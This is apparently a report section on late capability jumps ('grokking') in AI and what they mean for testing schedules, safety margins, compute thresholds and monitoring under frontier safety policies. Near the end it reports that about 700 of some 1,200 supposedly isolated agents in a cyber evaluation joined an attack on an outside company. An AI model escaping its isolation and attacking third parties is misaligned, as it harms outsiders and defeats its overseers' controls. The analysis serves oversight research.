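*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about surprise. It presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets an AI system choose its business strategy. The systems experiment at first but eventually settle on the strategies that look best given what they have observed, and new strategies become rare. The systems learn only about the strategies they try. Suppose a system reliably earns 10 from one strategy and wrongly estimates that another would earn 8, when it would earn 15. The system may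 never try the second strategy and so never correct its estimate.

In this model, the danger is stagnation, and a burst of new strategies is most likely after someone gives the system a new option. This result assumes that each system chooses from a fixed, though possibly enormous, set of options unless something outside expands it, and that the systems learn mainly from their own experience. A developer who regularly replaced the underlying AI model would keep disturbing the equilibrium, so the result isn't a strong reason to expect calm markets.

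### Discovery through play is not grokking

A program's score can jump when it first finds a good strategy. As with the Manufactoria puzzles, this isn't grokking if the program was doing badly in its own training game until then. The table shows how to tell discovery from late generalisation by also measuring the score against new opponents or under new rules.

| What happens | Score in the training game | Score against new opponents or rules |
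|---|---|---|
| A new strategy that works widely | Low, then rises | Rises at about the same time |
| A strategy that exploits one opponent | Low, then rises | Stays low |
| Late generalisation | High early on | Low for a long time, then rises |

Researchers don't always distinguish late improvements in generalisation from sudden jumps in the training score. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses the word "grokking" for a long period of almost no training reward followed by a rapid rise.

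Brunnermeier gives an example that does involve generalisation. A trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates might learn to always hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall. This strategy would do very well on the training data and fail badly when rates rose. For the system to grok, further training on the same data would have to teach it a rule that also worked when rates rose. That seems unlikely, because data from a long fall in rates contain little to favour such a rule over holding bonds.

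To test properly for grokking in a pricing game, researchers would train a neural network against, say, 20 rivals until its profits were close to the best possible. They would then keep training it for perhaps 100 times as long, and regularly test saved copies against ten other rivals and in markets with different costs. They would have to switch off learning during these tests, because the network might otherwise learn to beat each new rival during the test itself. The result would count as grokking if profits against the new rivals stayed low for a long time and then rose.

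No published experiment appears to have found sudden late improvements in generalisation in pricing, bidding or bargaining. The closest study is *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), which trained Q-learning programs together and then moved them to new settings. The programs had overfitted to their training rivals, so they stopped colluding, and further learning did not restore the collusion. When their available strategies were restricted, they kept colluding after the move, perhaps because they could not adapt as closely to one rival's behaviour.

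This is some evidence against late generalisation, but it isn't very strong. An ordinary Q-learning table stores a separate estimate for each situation, so what the program learns about one situation doesn't carry over to those it has never visited. A neural network could behave differently because its weights are shared across situations.

Other experiments have tested neural networks against unfamiliar opponents, and none of their results looks like grokking. *Options as responses* (2019) trained agents by letting them play each other, then measured their rewards against strategies they had never met. Two standard kinds of agent did barely better than chance, while a design that chose among responses to different opponents did much better. The paper did not report a late recovery by the agents that had failed.

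Language models have mostly improved on training cases and new cases at the same time. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained models to protect a person's interests when representing them against a strategic opponent. One model leaked private information 43 percentage points less often against its training opponent and 38 points less often against a new one. Performance against both opponents improved during training, without the long delay between the two improvements that grokking requires.

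*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap. After 180 steps of reinforcement learning, a model won 81.1% of its training games but only 54.4% of games it hadn't trained on. That leaves room for late improvement, but there was no sign of it in the next 60 steps. In games that included a language model never seen in training, the trained model's win rate on the majority side was 57.2% at step 180 and 54.2% at step 240. Sixty steps is very short compared with the delays in arithmetic, so longer training could still bring improvement.

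Improvement can also depend on how predictable the opponent is. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested three checkpoints of a language model in a competitive game between a hider and a seeker. When the model played the seeker, its average pay-off rose from 29.6 to 38.3 against an opponent with a simple rule (repeat what won, change what lost), but stayed close to zero against opponents designed to reason about the other player. When it played the hider against GPT-5.4, its pay-off fell from −7.3 to −17.5. A developer who tested the model only against the simple opponent would have greatly overestimated its strategic ability.

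Nim may be a better place to start looking for grokking than a market. Two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. An exact rule identifies the losing positions. If the heap sizes are written in binary with their digits aligned, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, so each column has two ones and the position is a losing one. A network could memorise the losing positions or learn the rule, as it can with modular addition.

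*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) reports an earlier finding by Zhou and Riis that systems trained in the style of AlphaZero, a self-play program, got worse at Nim as the boards grew. Nim has an exact rule for winning, but that wasn't enough to make it easy to learn. The experiment wasn't designed to test for grokking, though. With three heaps of up to 31 tokens, there are only 32,768 positions, so researchers could train a small network on half of them, keep training it long after it had mastered them, and test it on the rest. If it began to play the unseen positions well only late in training, that would show that grokking can produce strategic skill, although markets have no rule as exact as Nim's.

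## What late jumps mean for testing and oversight

The argument's fifth premise, that safeguards depend on foresight, is true of many safeguards. Strong protections take months to build, so a developer who starts only when a dangerous ability appears will be late. Most large AI companies plan ahead by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds such thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' published policies it covers.

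Developers test models at set points to find out when they are approaching a capability threshold. Some have tried to keep a safety margin by acting while a model is still too weak to reach the threshold before its next test. Lawmakers have added rules that apply once training uses a certain amount of computation, because developers can calculate that amount before training starts. A late jump could happen between two tests or make the safety margin impossible to measure, and it might need very little extra computation.

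### When developers have to test

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and riskier internal ones. The policy doesn't tie tests to fixed points in training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and during development too for those that reach "Critical".

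METR quotes the main testing rules from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table lists these rules alongside Anthropic's.

| Rules | When to assess a model | What triggers a new assessment | Role of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | For each Risk Report, and on releasing a significantly more capable model | Determining that an internal model is significantly riskier, with an analysis due in 30 days | The threshold for automated research counts expected progress as well as observed progress |
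| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | For every frontier model it plans to release, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Unexpectedly large gains from an update, or a change such as allowing fine-tuning | Forecasts help decide whether to assess a checkpoint during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | For the first external release | Meaningful new abilities or materially better performance in a later version | Reassessment depends on measured gains |
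| EU code of practice | Light tests at trigger points throughout, and a full assessment before release | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk; every six months for a developer's most capable models | Developers must act if they can foresee risks soon becoming unacceptable |

None of these rules sets how often models must be tested during a training run. The EU code comes closest. It requires signatories to define trigger points, which can be amounts of time or training computation, but lets them choose the spacing. DeepMind may run tests when a pre-training or post-training run ends, which would reveal a jump that happened during the run, but only after the run had ended.

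OpenAI's rule for testing during development depends most on foresight. If forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release, the company picks a checkpoint to assess. If the forecasters didn't foresee a jump, that test would not be scheduled. Forecasting was already part of OpenAI's first framework, which OpenAI (2023) described as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks".

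OpenAI reassesses a model after an update that brings unexpectedly large gains, but the updated model must be tested to discover those gains. DeepMind runs automated benchmarks first to look for them. This works if the benchmarks cover the skill that has improved, which is hard to guarantee when the improvement is unexpected.

These details also matter outside the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that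 law and the EU code.

### How far apart tests can be

Suppose a developer tests a network each time its training has grown fourfold, at steps 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and so on. If the network's generalisation improves between steps 5,000 and 50,000, only the test at step 16,000 falls during the improvement. If it improves between steps 3,000 and 30,000, which is also a tenfold increase in training, two tests do. If the whole improvement happens between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the developer sees the network fail at step 4,000 and pass at step 16,000, with no sign of the change in between.

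More generally, if tests come at each r-fold increase and the rise is spread over an s-fold increase, the average number of tests during the rise is

ln s / ln r

This assumes that the rise is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale. For a tenfold rise and fourfold spacing between tests, an average of 1.66 tests fall during the rise, so the developer gets two tests about two thirds of the time and one otherwise. For a twofold rise with the same spacing, the average is 0.5, so half of such rises fall entirely between tests.

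Both kinds have occurred in small networks. The division run took from about step 100,000 to about step 1,000,000 to generalise, so a test at step 256,000 would have caught it with about three quarters of the training still to go. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, test loss fell between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so the drop would have fallen between the tests at 4,000 and 16,000.

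Closer spacing solves the problem at a price.

| Tests at each | Tests per hundredfold increase in training | Tests during a twofold rise | Longest a completed jump can go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold increase | 3–4 | 0 or 1 | Until training has grown 4-fold |
| 2-fold increase | 6–7 | 1 | Until training has grown 2-fold |
| 1.4-fold increase | 13–14 | 2 | Until training has grown 1.4-fold |
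| 1.1-fold increase | 48–49 | 7 or 8 | Until training has grown 1.1-fold |

If a full evaluation takes a team a hypothetical two weeks, fourfold spacing requires about seven weeks of work per hundredfold increase, and 1.4-fold spacing requires about 27. The closer spacing gives the developer two readings during a twofold rise, the minimum needed to see that a score is climbing and roughly how fast.

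Tests spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale are very unevenly spaced in time. If a run trains at a constant speed for 100 days and is tested each time the total amount of training quadruples, the last three tests fall on about days 6, 25 and 100, which leaves 75 days between the final two. Testing every ten days takes ten tests, and total training grows only 1.1-fold between the last two. The early gaps are proportionally wider, with total training doubling between days 10 and 20, but the model is usually less capable then. Fixed calendar intervals therefore seem better than fixed multiples of training for a large run.

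Under rules it adopted in October 2024, Anthropic did a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts computation for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic had lengthened this interval from three months because frequent deadlines had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of running them thoroughly and improving their methods. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days late, and says the extra time made the tests better. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

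Testing more often can make each test worse, and a weak test may show a score near zero both before and after a jump. One compromise is to run a light automated test at every checkpoint and a full evaluation when the light test's score changes. The EU code allows this because it combines light tests with full assessments. The compromise fails only if the light test can't detect the ability, but that is quite likely for the most worrying abilities, such as helping someone plan a biological attack.

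Saved checkpoints also let a developer work out afterwards when a network improved. If it failed at step 4,000 and passed at step 16,000, the developer can test the checkpoint at step 8,000, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, and then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Five extra tests narrow the gap from a factor of four to about 4%. This comes too late to warn anyone about that run, but it shows how steep the rise was and therefore how closely to space the tests next time.

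### Margins that nobody can measure

A safety margin is meant to make it safe to test models at wide intervals. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. If a model that passes its tests would need six times as much effective compute to reach a threshold, and the next tests come after a fourfold increase, the model can't cross the threshold between tests.

This works only if tests show how far away the threshold is, but accuracy near zero looks the same whether a network needs 10% more training to generalise or ten times as much. Anthropic ran into this difficulty. One set of its tests wasn't designed to establish the buffer, and its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It dropped the buffer figure in 2024 and asked its teams for informal estimates instead. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to release a model under existing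 protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't specify a distance.

In 2024 Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. That was a reasonable judgement about the average, though benchmarks show many exceptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour, but lists as one limitation of this argument the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

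### Gains that computation thresholds miss

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. These thresholds are good for deciding which developers should have duties at all, because they are easy to check in advance and average performance follows computation fairly closely.

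Compute thresholds are bad at detecting particular abilities, especially ones that appear after pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 5% on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.45 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold. But reinforcement learning might have taken the model from solving no problems of some kind to solving nearly all of them, as happened with the Manufactoria puzzles. California's law sensibly counts the computation used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but such a small addition can still leave the total below a threshold. Giving a model better tools and instructions uses no training computation at all. In a post about updating its framework, OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, and "sometimes without major new training runs".

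A frontier model has the opposite problem, because it may cross the legal threshold long before training ends. After that, the threshold gives no signal, however much the model improves.

Anthropic's recent progress shows that computation can be a poor measure even of average gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this, and attributed most of it to AI systems helping with research. If developers test models at each fourfold increase in computation, nearly twice as much progress would now occur between tests as before.

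### Which safeguards work after a surprise

Testing the final weights catches a late jump, however sudden, if the tests cover the ability and are good enough to get the model to show it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

Fine-tuning makes earlier test results out of date. A retest should look for new abilities and repeat the old safety tests, because further training can also remove good behaviour. The ungrokking experiments are an extreme example of this loss. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't make them retest it.

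Internal monitoring depends less on predicting a model's abilities, because it looks for dangerous actions. OpenAI says it monitors its model Astra whenever it acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. This would help if an ability jumped halfway through a training run, when the next formal test might be weeks away. But a monitor can detect an ability only once the model uses it, and the model's reasoning may reveal little, as with GPT-4's plans in the pricing experiments.

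In a staged release, a small group of users gets the model first. They may find abilities that the testers missed while the developer can still withdraw access. This helps with any kind of surprise, but it offers no protection before release and can't work once the weights are public.

Limiting further training is the only measure here that directly prevents a late jump. It is hard to know when to stop, because accuracy may not show whether more training would bring one. A fixed cap would also give up any late benefits, such as the resistance to attacks that some image networks developed. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is more practical than a fixed cap, but a test has to detect the ability first.

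### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026 are a useful example. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes a February launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first Critical model, and a limited rollout began two days later.

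OpenAI found the evidence in tests before customers had the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

OpenAI's safeguards look rather late by its own rule for Critical models. The rule requires safeguards during development, and Astra was already well into development when the evidence appeared. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI then tightened its sandboxes (sealed environments for running models), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also began preparing another version of its framework. These steps were sensible, but they couldn't protect anyone during the weeks before OpenAI took them. Outsiders can't tell how long that period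 was without results from earlier checkpoints.

An earlier case went better. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI explained how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing before they reached it.

The move from High to Critical is not an example of grokking, because the February and September models were different models. It also isn't evidence of a sudden gain. If High were 60 and Critical were 80 on a 100-point scale of cyber ability, new models that improved steadily by three points a month would get from one threshold to the other in just under seven months. The labels are also imprecise, because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so the February model may have been below the true High level or well above it.

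For planning, though, the speed of progress matters more than whether it comes smoothly or in jumps. If a company needed a year to build Critical safeguards and didn't start until the first High model appeared, it would have finished about five months late even if progress had been smooth.

### Precaution before training or tests afterwards?

Some people conclude that developers should have safeguards ready before training starts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay published on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January while it improved its security and alignment work, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also called for laws that would make companies assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally,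 and would let regulators block either step. Eadicicco (2026) describes the same essay in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as announcing a pause in general releases. A company can delay both training and release, but a pause in releases alone doesn't stop a model from learning or its developer from using it.

The argument for taking precautions early is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability only in weights that already exist, which someone could steal or use. If nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, waiting for a test result before adding protections means leaving the model unprotected for some time.

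The main objection to assessing a model before training is that it can't yet be examined, so the assessment must rely on forecasts, which a late jump would make wrong. This is a good objection to deciding in advance which abilities a model will have, but a much weaker one to precautions that work whatever the model learns, such as protecting the weights, isolating the computers it runs on and logging what it does. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models are an example of such precautions.

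Stopping or delaying training is harder to justify, because the developer is certain to lose time and the jump may never come. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. In its early policies, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards fell behind. It now commits to delay mainly when it has a significant lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards, although it says it may pause in other cases.

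The opposing view is that good tests of finished models are enough. A jump during training harms nobody if the model isn't in use, and a developer who tests the exact weights before release will find an ability that appeared late as easily as one that appeared early. This argument holds for grokking, which can't happen in a frozen model.

It fails as a complete policy because developers use their unreleased models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering. Model 2 was more capable than Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Three generations could therefore pass within one six-month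 reporting period. Anthropic's 30-day rule is meant to cover this gap, but the 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, not when staff begin using it.

Models can also do harm while developers are testing them. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The incident shows that testing an unreleased model is itself risky and needs safeguards before anyone knows the result, though nothing suggests that a late jump caused it.

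Tests of finished models also may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's report of February 2026 and found that models already scored too high on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for the tests to distinguish them. Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A score stuck near the maximum hides progress just as a score stuck near zero does. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

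Anthropic eventually declared that a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress had been met, although no test result showed this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the decision depended on a forecast, and a policy that relied only on testing finished models would not yet have triggered it.
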